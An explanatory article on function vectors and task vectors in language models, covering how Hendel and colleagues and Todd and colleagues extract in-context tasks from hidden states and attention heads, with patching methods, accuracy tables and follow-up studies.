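# Function vectors and task vectors: extracting an in-context task as one activation vector

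## What is a function vector, and what must a reader know to follow the experiments?

A function vector is a list of a few thousand numbers that represents a task, such as "give the opposite of this word", inside a language model. Researchers record it while the model works through examples of the task. If they later add it to the model's internal state, the model will often carry out the task on a new word, even though the prompt contains no examples or instruction.

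Given the prompt "big: small, hot: cold, early: late, fast:", a decent language model will continue with "slow", because it can infer from the three pairs that it should give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted a vector for this task from GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They recorded what a few selected components of the model produced at the end of many antonym prompts, averaged each component's recordings over the prompts, and added the averages together to get the antonym vector. Without the vector, GPT-J continued the phrase 'The word "limitless", means' with "without limits". With the vector added, it wrote "finite". In a sentence about looking up "marriage" in a dictionary, the same vector produced "divorce".

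The method doesn't always work. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports a similar experiment, also on GPT-J among other models. On antonyms, GPT-J was right 78% of the time with examples in the prompt and 68% of the time with only the vector. With neither, it was still right 43% of the time, so it evidently guesses opposites fairly often from a bare adjective and an arrow. A vector's score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

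### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-J). Given a prompt, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, it picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs again. "The model answers 'slow'" means that "slow" got the highest probability after the last token of the prompt. Todd and colleagues kept only antonym pairs in which both words are single tokens (2,398 pairs), so that a single prediction shows whether the answer is right. For tasks with longer answers, they generally checked the first token.

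All the models in question are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers: 28 in GPT-J, 80 in the largest version of Llama 2, the open model family from Meta. At every layer the model holds one vector for each token of the prompt. This is the token's hidden state, and in GPT-J it is 4,096 numbers long. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and each layer changes it by adding to it:

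$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's MLP (a small feed-forward network), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head. GPT-J has 16 heads per layer. Applied layer by layer, the formula makes the final hidden state the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the MLPs and heads. The model converts the last token's final hidden state into next-token probabilities.

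Many papers call this running sum the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it well as a communication channel that the components of all layers share. Its additive structure makes function vectors possible. Adding a vector $v$ at some layer, so that $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v$, is the same kind of operation that the model's own heads perform, and later layers receive the sum with nothing to mark which part came from outside.

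An MLP works on one token at a time, while an attention head reads from the current token and all earlier ones. The head gives each of these tokens a weight, takes a weighted mixture of what it reads, and writes the result into the current token's hidden state, as the update rule in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out. Only heads can therefore move information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-J runs the heads and the MLP of a layer in parallel, while Llama models run the heads first, so the MLP can read their output. The sum has the same form in both cases.

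In the earlier prompt "big: small, hot: cold, early: late, fast:", the model makes its prediction at the final colon, but the evidence that the task is antonyms is at earlier tokens. Information about the task has to reach that colon through attention heads, so Todd and colleagues searched among the heads, and Hendel and colleagues took the entire hidden state at the last token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which studies a quite different question, also examines the last token because it is the only position with access to the whole prompt.

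### The prompts

In-context learning means performing a task shown by examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights as fine-tuning does. Each example, such as "big: small", is called a demonstration. The prompt ends with a query, such as "fast", and the model must supply its output.

The experiments need prompts that do not show the task, and there are two standard kinds. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, only "fast:". A shuffled-label prompt keeps the demonstrations but mixes up their outputs, as in "big: cold, hot: late, early: small, fast:".

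A zero-shot prompt lacks the task, the layout of the examples, and any hint that the answer should be a common adjective. A shuffled-label prompt keeps the real prompt's words, length and layout, and changes only which output goes with which input. If a head behaves differently on the real prompt and the shuffled one, the pairing is the likely reason. Shuffling doesn't hide the task completely, because models can infer some tasks from wrong labels, a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that Todd and colleagues note. The prompts in Todd and colleagues' experiments had ten demonstrations, each with "Q:" before the input and "A:" before the output.

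### Patching, or how to get from correlation to cause

If hidden states differ between antonym prompts and translation prompts, a classifier trained only on those states, called a probe, could probably tell the two kinds of prompt apart very well. Its success would show that the hidden states contain information about the task, but not that the model uses that information. The probe might be relying on the topic of the words or the language of the outputs.

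*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces how the field moved away from probes for roughly this reason. Researchers had often made claims from probing studies without testing them causally. Causal interventions spread widely after 2020, when Vig and colleagues scored individual neurons and attention heads by how intervening on them changed the output. The approach draws on the philosopher David Lewis's account of causes as things without which the effect would not have happened, and on Judea Pearl's mathematics of direct and indirect effects.

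The method is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates with facts about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with its saved value from the Louvre run. If the output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for each component of interest.

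For antonyms, the first run uses the real demonstrations and the second uses a shuffled-label or zero-shot prompt. If patching one head's output from the first run into the second raises the probability of "slow", that head helps cause the answer. This increase is the head's indirect effect, so called because the prompt affects the answer through the head.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Putting activations from a good run into a bad one shows what is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while putting activations from a bad run into a good one shows what is *necessary* for it. Neither implies the other. For example, if two heads both carry the task and either is enough, patching in one restores the answer, but breaking one changes nothing because the other still supplies the task. Inserting a vector into a prompt without demonstrations tests sufficiency. If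 it succeeds, the vector is enough to trigger the task, but a separate experiment is needed to show whether the model depends on that vector when it reads real demonstrations.

Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that an activation from a late layer contains the results of every earlier layer in its run. Patching the hidden state at layer 12, for example, carries over everything that layers 1 to 12 computed, so a successful patch at one layer doesn't mean that layer did the relevant computation.

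When an experiment overwrites an activation, the new value comes from a real run of the model. Adding a vector can push the hidden state further than it ever goes by itself, and a large enough push in any of many directions might change the answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests this by also adding other vectors of the same length, and the results depended on the model. In a Llama model, the correct function vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the correct vector scored 0.544, three comparison directions scored between 0.612 and 0.665, and only a random direction was clearly weaker, at 0.175. The direction therefore matters a great deal in Llama, but in Qwen other structured vectors of the same length can produce much of the effect. Even in Llama, the evidence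 doesn't show that the added vector recreates a state the model reaches naturally.

### Where the idea came from

In 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in-context learning in large language models in the paper that introduced GPT-3. For the next few years, people knew it mainly as a behaviour: models gave the right answer when the prompt included examples. Researchers had several competing explanations of how it worked inside the model.

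One explanation, proposed by Olsson and colleagues in 2022, was that most in-context learning comes from induction heads, which copy from the prompt. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a pattern it has already seen. Literal copying can't explain antonyms, since "slow" appears nowhere in the prompt.

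Another account was implicit gradient descent, the idea that reading the examples has an effect, within one run, like that of training the weights on them. Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on linear regression and found that these models had learned a procedure resembling gradient descent. Dai and colleagues argued for a similar link in real language models, on classification tasks. Hendel and colleagues noted that a learner in linear regression is looking for the coefficients, but nobody could say what the equivalent was for a language model that turns "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" into "Yellow".

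Their proposal was that the coefficients are a vector inside the model. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the transformer. The claim is that

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ compresses the demonstrations into one vector and $f$ applies that vector to the query without looking at the demonstrations again. Nothing in the architecture forces this. Attention lets every layer see both the demonstrations and the query, so the model could just as well compare the query with each example at the moment of answering and never form a rule. The claim could have turned out false, and it is a good deal stronger than saying that the hidden state contains information about the task.

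The other group, at Northeastern University, approached the idea from computer science. Bau (2023), in a blog post also titled *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, starts from Alonzo Church's 1936 work on functions that take other functions as data, and asks whether neural networks learn to do the same. On this view, a function vector works like a reference to a function in a program. A function vector for antonyms, for example, triggers a procedure already in the rest of the model rather than storing the antonym of every word.

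Todd and colleagues use antonyms to argue that the later layers of a language model must do something nonlinear with a function vector, rather than just add it as a constant offset. Constant offsets do capture some relations between word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. For example, one offset takes many countries roughly to their capitals. Earlier in 2023, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had found similar arithmetic in the late layers of language models. But a constant offset can't produce antonyms. Let $w$ be the vector for "big" and $w'$ the vector for "small", and suppose one offset $v$ turned any word into its opposite. Then $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$. Adding the equations gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ is zero and "big" and "small" have the same vector. Yet a single function vector produces a fair share of antonyms, in both directions.

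The two groups worked independently and on different sets of tasks, and GPT-J was the only model they both used. Their preprints went online on the same day in October 2023, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) call a "terrific coincidence" on the project page of *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Later papers sometimes get this history wrong. For example, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes Todd and colleagues in its background section as extending the work of Hendel and colleagues.

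### The names

The vocabulary is a mess, and one of the terms has two unrelated meanings.

| Name | What it is | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector (activations) | The hidden state at the last token of a demonstration prompt, at one layer | Put it in place of the hidden state in a zero-shot prompt |
| Function vector | The sum of the average outputs of a few selected attention heads | Add it to the hidden state at one layer |
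| In-context vector | A direction computed from how activations differ between contrasting examples | Add it at every layer, with adjustable strength |
| Task vector (weights) | The weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights before fine-tuning | Add it to the model's weights, or subtract it |

The last of these is the oldest. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, coined "task vector" for the difference $\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task. Adding $\tau$ to the weights gives the model the skill, and subtracting it removes the skill. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Hendel and colleagues say in a footnote that they reused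 the name on purpose, because the motivation was similar.

Both senses of "task vector" are still in use. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) and *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) use it for a difference of weights, and *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) uses it for the hidden state of Hendel and colleagues. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) wrongly describes Hendel and colleagues' task vectors as coming from "contrastive prompts". They come from a single demonstration prompt, with nothing subtracted. The mean-difference vector, by contrast, is the average hidden state on demonstration prompts minus the average on zero-shot prompts. Some later papers also call it a function vector.

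In-context vectors, introduced by Liu and colleagues in late 2023, are the method most similar to function vectors, but the two suit different tasks. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested both on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Function vectors did better on every task with one precise answer, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, while in-context vectors did better at shifting the tone of a text, such as making a toxic sentence harmless.

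If it is unclear which kind of task vector a paper uses, the quickest check is the vector's size. For GPT-J, a task vector made from activations has 4,096 entries, while one made from weights has an entry for every weight in the model, about six billion.

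## How is a task vector taken from a hidden state?

To test their claim that a run splits into learning and application, Hendel and colleagues had to specify where in the model learning ends and application begins. In a prompt like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model predicts the answer at the last arrow. They proposed that the first $L$ layers work out the rule from the demonstrations and write it into that arrow's hidden state as a vector $\theta$. The layers above $L$ then combine $\theta$ with the query to get "Yellow".

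The idea comes from statistical learning theory, in which a learner picks one function from a family (the hypothesis class) by setting its parameters. In Hendel and colleagues' version, the family is the set of functions the upper layers can compute from a query as $\theta$ varies, and the demonstrations affect the output only by determining $\theta$.

An ordinary run doesn't separate the two parts. The first $L$ layers can attend to the query as well as the demonstrations, so $\theta$ may depend on the query. The layers above $L$ can still attend to the demonstrations, so the answer may not depend on $\theta$ at all.

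### Two runs and one overwritten state

The procedure closes off both routes by using two separate runs:

1. Write the demonstrations, followed by a dummy query $x'$ that has nothing to do with the real one: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model and record the last arrow's hidden state after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Start a new run on the real query alone, "Corn →", and compute layers 1 to $L$.
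4. Overwrite the arrow's hidden state with $\theta$, compute the remaining layers, and read off the prediction.

The dummy query is there to keep the answer to the real query out of $\theta$. If the first prompt ended in "Corn →", the arrow's state might already contain "Yellow" by layer $L$, and copying it into a second run on corn would reproduce the answer without the model applying any rule. With "Plum" in the first prompt, any answer in $\theta$ would be "Purple". If the model still outputs "Yellow" for corn, the upper layers must have applied something more general than a stored answer.

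Hendel and colleagues also tried the more obvious fix of keeping the real query in the prompt and blocking the arrow's attention to it. Accuracy was poor, and they don't say why. One plausible reason is that models aren't trained with attention blocked this way, so the blocked run produces a state unlike those the upper layers normally receive. A dummy query would avoid this problem because it leaves the prompt looking ordinary.

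Apart from differences in positional encoding, running the model on "Corn →" alone has the same effect as blocking the upper layers' attention to the demonstrations. The arrow in the second run could be any token, because step 4 overwrites its state.

Step 4 also overwrites any information about corn that the arrow's state picked up in the first $L$ layers, so the upper layers have to get it again by attending to the "Corn" token. This limits $L$ in both directions. If $L$ is too low, the arrow's state won't contain the rule yet. If $L$ is too high, the state will already be turning into an answer about plums, and too few layers will be left to read "Corn" and work out a new answer.

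### Choosing the layer

The theory doesn't specify $L$, so Hendel and colleagues tried different layers and chose the one with the best accuracy on a development set of queries reserved for this purpose. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all three LLaMA models, even though the models have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) repeated the search on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 far more varied tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or classifying a topic. A second language model graded the answers. Layer 15 was best on average, and scores rose clearly there for tasks that began with "convert", "classify" or "analyze". Tasks that began with "edit" or "describe" scored about the same at every layer.

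Choosing the layer on a development set matters because the best of 30 or 60 layers will score well partly by luck. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reran the method in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* and reported accuracy at whichever layer scored highest, which slightly biases the result in the vector's favour.

Later researchers often average as well. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the usual practice as averaging the arrow states over several prompts for the same task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) used prompts with 60 demonstrations each, averaged the states at every layer, and picked the layer for each task by testing the averages on 100 queries. Averaging dilutes the traces that a single prompt's query and demonstrations leave in $\theta$. It also tests something slightly different from Hendel and colleagues'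 claim that the model compresses the one set of demonstrations it has just read, because an average over many sets can succeed even if each single compression is poor.

### How much the vector restores

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks in four categories, all with one-token answers. The algorithmic tasks use letters, for example giving the next letter of the alphabet or the last item of a list. The translation tasks are between English and French or Spanish. The linguistic tasks cover plurals, verb forms and antonyms, and the knowledge tasks include naming a country's capital or a person's native language. The models were LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B, where B stands for billion weights.

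Each model was given the query alone, the query and $\theta$, or the query and the demonstrations. The first two runs differ only in that $\theta$ overwrites the arrow's state in the second, so any difference in their answers comes from the vector.

Across the seven models, the vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the demonstrations gave. With the query alone, accuracy was only 10–20%. For LLaMA 13B, averaging the 18 tasks in the full results gives 0.15 with the query alone, 0.79 with the vector and 0.87 with demonstrations. The individual tasks vary a lot more, as these results for GPT-J show:

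| Task (GPT-J) | Query alone | Query and vector | Query and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Person to native language | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Last item of a list | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| To lowercase | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Next letter | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

As in the capital-city result, the vector typically recovers most of the accuracy but not all of it. Lowercasing is the worst case in the table. GPT-J does it perfectly with demonstrations but fails more than half the time with the vector. The vector scored 0.94 on lowercasing in LLaMA 13B and 1.00 in LLaMA 30B and Pythia 12B, so the task itself isn't the obstacle.

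On "next letter", GPT-J did better with the vector than with the demonstrations it came from, as did LLaMA 13B (1.00 against 0.94) and Pythia 12B (0.96 against 0.76). Perhaps the letters in the demonstrations sometimes distract the model, and they are absent when it runs with the vector, but Hendel and colleagues didn't test this. The samples also look small. The vector's scores are multiples of 0.02, which would fit 50 test queries per task, and the alphabet has only 26 letters. I wouldn't read much into a gap of a few points, though Pythia's is harder to dismiss.

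The translation results depend on direction, which an average over tasks doesn't show. In Pythia 2.8B, the vector for Spanish to English scored 0.76, close to the 0.82 from demonstrations. The vector for English to Spanish scored 0.26, compared with 0.76 from demonstrations.

A high score is weak evidence that a vector carries anything if the model already scores well without demonstrations. LLaMA 30B, for example, gives the first item of a list 96% of the time with no demonstrations, compared with 98% with the vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successful only if it comes close to in-context accuracy and also beats zero-shot accuracy.

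Dong and colleagues' rerun supports the main result. They tested 33 tasks on LLaMA 13B, taking each vector from a prompt with ten demonstrations. Average accuracy rose from 10.3% with the query alone to 72.3% with the vector. That is below the 79% above, partly because their set includes two-way mappings, such as changing uppercase letters to lowercase and lowercase to uppercase, where the vector reached only 51%. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) later used the method as one of their baselines on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*.

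### Does the model use the vector when it can see the demonstrations?

The evidence so far is that $\theta$ can replace the demonstrations when they are removed. In an ordinary in-context run they are still present, and the upper layers might use them directly instead of relying on $\theta$.

Hendel and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks that take the same inputs but give different outputs, such as "next letter" and "to uppercase". They gave the model demonstrations of task A and a real query, then overwrote the last arrow's state at layer $L$ with the vector for task B. The upper layers could still attend to the demonstrations of A.

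| Demonstrations show (A) | Vector comes from (B) | Accuracy on A, nothing overwritten | Accuracy on B, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly did task B. In the verb example, it produced "-ing" forms 95% of the time after a prompt full of pairs like "go → went". Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on $\theta$ and largely disregards the demonstrations. They suggest that the other two pairs scored lower because using the vector loses some accuracy anyway, and perhaps because the demonstrations interfered somewhat.

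The table doesn't show how often the model still did task A. But the next letter is never the uppercase form of the same letter, so if the model did B on 77% of queries, it can have done A on at most 23%, down from 92%. That is a big drop for a change to one token's state. The list pair is weaker evidence, because LLaMA models often give the first item of a list by default.

However, overwriting the arrow's state both removes the vector for A and inserts one for a competing task. If the inserted state had come from a prompt that shows no task, the upper layers might have recovered A from the demonstrations. The experiment shows that a clear task in the arrow's state overrides the demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the upper layers can't use the demonstrations when the arrow's state carries no task.

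Dong and colleagues attribute the result to the last arrow's position, because only its hidden state can contain information from the whole prompt. The earlier arrows' hidden states seem to have much less influence on the answer.

### A test of the split that moves no vector

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, tested the split between learning and application differently. They left the prompt intact but blocked attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer upward. If the model has finished learning the task by that layer, this should not make its translations worse. They moved the starting layer up one layer at a time and measured how well the model translated whole sentences between English and French, using BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation.

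With the cut in the lowest layers, the score was close to zero. It rose steeply in the middle layers, with jumps of more than 20 BLEU points, then levelled off well before the top layer. The score for LLaMA 7B levelled off around layer 14 of 32 when translating into English and around layer 18 when translating into French. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, which also has 32 layers, it levelled off only around layer 25. Past that point, attending to the demonstrations improved the score by almost nothing, as expected from the split.

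To check whether the model had finished reading its whole input by then, Sia and colleagues cut off attention to all of it, including the sentence to translate. In GPT-Neo and LLaMA, the cut model did not match the uncut model at any layer. So the upper layers can do without the demonstrations but still need the query, as $f(x;\theta)$ requires.

Their experiment doesn't show that the task fits into a single vector, because every token of the source sentence could read the demonstrations before the cut, and the task could be spread across all of those tokens. In Hendel and colleagues' second run, only the arrow's state comes from the demonstration prompt. The two experiments together make a better case than either would alone, at least for translation. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the same kind of cut to tasks made of two steps and finds that the model learns the steps in different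 layers. For such tasks there is no single $L$ below which the model learns and above which it applies what it learned.

### Is it the same vector each time?

If $\theta$ represents the task, it should be similar whichever demonstrations and dummy query produced it. Hendel and colleagues checked this in LLaMA 7B by extracting 50 vectors for each task, each from a different set of demonstrations and a different dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The vectors for each task formed their own cluster, and clusters for tasks of the same category lay near one another.

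t-SNE can make clusters look cleaner than they are, so the more useful evidence is a comparison of the distances between the vectors themselves. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks.

Some clustering would appear even if $\theta$ recorded only the kind of words in the prompt, since prompts about countries and prompts about letters differ in more than the task. But several of the tasks share inputs. "Present to past" and "present to gerund" both start from the same verbs, and they still formed separate clusters. Their demonstrations have different outputs, though, so the clusters alone don't show whether $\theta$ stores a rule or a list of typical outputs. The insertion experiments are better evidence on this, because the vector has to produce the right output for a new input.

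### What overwriting the whole state leaves open

The accuracy test shows that $\theta$ is sufficient for many simple tasks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often describe such a result as *the* mechanism, when other routes through the model might work equally well. It endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions. The conflict test partly addresses whether $\theta$ is necessary, with the gap described above.

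It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond simple tasks, a limitation Hendel and colleagues acknowledge. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) replicated the result on a knowledge task, where a vector made from three or more demonstrations did as well as the demonstrations themselves, but the same method worked badly on a categorization task.

The arrow's state also contains more than the task, such as the prompt's layout and the model's representation of "Plum". Overwriting transfers all of this, so some of the improvement over the query-alone run may come from information about the answer's format. Tikhonov and colleagues' results suggest this. Their grader marked format and correctness separately, and answers produced with the vector consistently scored higher on format.

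Overwriting the state also doesn't show how the task got into it. In GPT-J, the state after layer 12 includes the outputs of 192 attention heads, and replacing it replaces all of them, whether or not they carried the task. Todd and colleagues studied individual heads instead.

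## How is a function vector built from attention heads?

Todd and colleagues started with an experiment much like Hendel and colleagues' overwriting test. They ran GPT-J on a set of antonym prompts and averaged the last token's hidden state after layer 12. They then added this average to the last token's hidden state at the same layer in zero-shot prompts. GPT-J answered with the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

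The average state contains something that can trigger the task, but its effect is small. Across the six tasks studied most closely, adding it raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%. One likely reason is that a zero-shot run already has much of what the state contains, such as the representation of the colon, so adding the whole average doubles a lot of material unrelated to the task.

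Todd and colleagues wanted a more effective vector, so they looked for the particular attention heads that bring the task to the last token.

### Scoring every head

Take one task $t$, say antonyms, and a set $P_t$ of prompts that each show ten demonstrations and end in a query. Todd and colleagues used 100 such prompts per task and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Write $a_{\ell j}(p)$ for the vector that head $j$ of layer $\ell$ adds to the last token's hidden state on prompt $p$. The head's average output on the task is

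$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Averaging over prompts with different queries does much the same job as the dummy query in Hendel and colleagues' method.

Next, they took a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$ whose query has the correct answer $y$, and ran the model on it twice. The first run was an ordinary one. In the second, they replaced one head's output at the last token with its average from the real prompts, and let the later layers react to the change. If $f(p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after prompt $p$, the head's indirect effect on this prompt is

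$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

(CIE stands for causal indirect effect.) They repeated this for every head on 25 shuffled-label prompts for each task in a set $\mathcal{T}$. The head's average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over all prompts $\tilde p$ of all tasks $t$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{25\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t,\,\tilde p} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

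The set $\mathcal{T}$ includes only what Todd and colleagues call abstractive tasks, in which the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. It also excludes any task on which the model, given ten demonstrations, does no better than always giving the most common answer. For GPT-J, 18 tasks qualified.

The heads with the highest average indirect effects form a set $\mathcal{A}$, the function-vector heads. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

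$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Every task's function vector uses the same ten attention heads in GPT-J. The antonym and translation vectors differ only because these heads have different average outputs on the two tasks.

Individual heads have small effects. The best head raises the probability of the correct answer by an average of about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B, and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Most heads have no measurable effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes the distribution of these scores as a peak at zero with a long tail to the right. The heads in that tail are mostly in the middle layers, though in GPT-NeoX 20B they cluster somewhat earlier, in layers 10 to 20 of 44.

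### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model has only three heads, A, B and C. On an antonym prompt with shuffled labels, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05. Patching in head A's average output raises this to 0.25, B's raises it to 0.12, and C's leaves it unchanged. The indirect effects are therefore 0.20, 0.07 and 0. Suppose the effects on a translation prompt are 0.02, 0.09 and 0.

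| Head | Effect on antonyms | Effect on translation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If we keep two heads, they are A and B. Let the hidden state have just three numbers, and let the average outputs on real antonym prompts be (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) for A, (0.1, 0.4, 0.0) for B and (2.0, −1.5, 1.0) for C. The antonym vector is the sum of the first two:

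$$v_{\text{antonym}} = (0.6, -0.2, 0.1) + (0.1, 0.4, 0.0) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$$

Head C writes by far the longest vector, but it is excluded because the score measures a head's effect on the answer, regardless of how much the head writes. If the last token's hidden state in a zero-shot prompt is (1.0, 0.5, −0.3), adding the function vector changes it to (1.7, 0.7, −0.2), which the remaining layers then process.

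For translation, we would use the same two heads but take their averages from translation prompts, which would give a different vector. If we used only one head, we would choose A because it has the highest overall average, although it hardly helps with translation.

### How many heads, and at which layer

Todd and colleagues chose ten heads for GPT-J by trying different numbers. On most of 18 tasks, zero-shot accuracy began to level off at around ten, although some tasks kept improving with more. For larger models, they used more heads, roughly in proportion to each model's total. They added the vector about a third of the way through the model's layers, because this worked well in practice.

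| Model | Heads in total | Heads kept | Share | Injection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | 9 of 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | 14 of 40 |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | 15 of 44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | 26 of 80 |

Both settings are rules of thumb, and tuning them on the same tasks used to measure the headline accuracy could make the method look better than it is. One partial safeguard is that Todd and colleagues chose the heads using only abstractive tasks but also tested the vectors on extractive tasks, in which the model has to pick something out of the prompt, such as the animal in a list of objects. GPT-J did this much more often with the vector than without it, so the heads weren't useful only for the kind of task used to select them.

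Later researchers have reused these settings, sometimes with changes. Brumley and colleagues used 20 heads and layer 11 for Pythia 6.9B because it has as many heads as Llama 2 7B. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) uses sets of 100 heads that Todd and colleagues released for Llama 2 7B and 13B, although their paper gives 20 and 50 for these models. It also selects 100 heads for each of three Llama 3 models, about a tenth of all the heads in the 8-billion-parameter versions. The "function vector" for Llama 2 7B may therefore be a sum over 20 heads in one paper and over 100 in another.

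Using more heads can also reduce accuracy. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the method to a model that reads both images and text, with tasks about how objects in a picture relate to each other. Accuracy rose quickly as the number of heads grew, peaked at between 6 and 12 heads, and then declined. The paper's explanation is that the less informative heads add noise.

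### Why outputs from different layers fit into one sum

The ten heads used to build GPT-J's function vector are spread over many layers. One of them is head 6 of layer 24, but the vector is added at layer 9, so that head's contribution enters the model 15 layers earlier than where it was computed.

The sum is at least well defined. Inside a layer, each head works in a small space of its own, which in GPT-J has 256 dimensions. The usual description of a transformer joins the outputs of all 16 heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix, $W^O_\ell$. Todd and colleagues follow a 2021 analysis by Elhage and colleagues, who showed that this is the same as cutting the matrix into one block per head and letting each head project its own output:

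$$a_{\ell j} = \mathrm{head}_{\ell j}\, W^O_{\ell j}$$

After the projection, the output of every head in every layer has the same dimension as the hidden state. The hidden state is a running sum, so the output of a head in layer 8 is still one of its terms when it reaches layer 12.

Layers 10 and 25 may treat the same direction differently even though they share a space. Todd and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Zhao and colleagues that swapping neighbouring layers often changes the output very little. This supports moving a vector by a layer or two, but not by 15.

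They therefore also tested adding each head's average output at that head's own layer. On zero-shot prompts in GPT-J, this did about as well as adding the sum at a single layer for most of the six tasks, but it did worse on English-to-French translation and better on converting present-tense verbs to past tense. On shuffled-label prompts, the two methods matched on all six tasks. These results suggest that adding all the outputs at one layer loses little performance.

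In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) found that inserting each head's average output at its original location gave higher accuracy than adding the sum of those averages at one layer. This held in three newer models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, with a gap of up to 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had searched for the best layer at which to add the sum, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the gap.

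However, Pham and colleagues build their vectors from instructions, such as "Find the antonym", and 20 heads, whereas Todd and colleagues use demonstrations and 10 heads. Pham and colleagues suggest that the model stores the task in a distributed way and that a single insertion captures less of it. Inserting each head's output at its own layer also removes the need to choose an injection layer. Unlike this method, the single summed vector lets researchers vary the injection layer to see where the vector stops working. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, that happens about two thirds of the way up the model.

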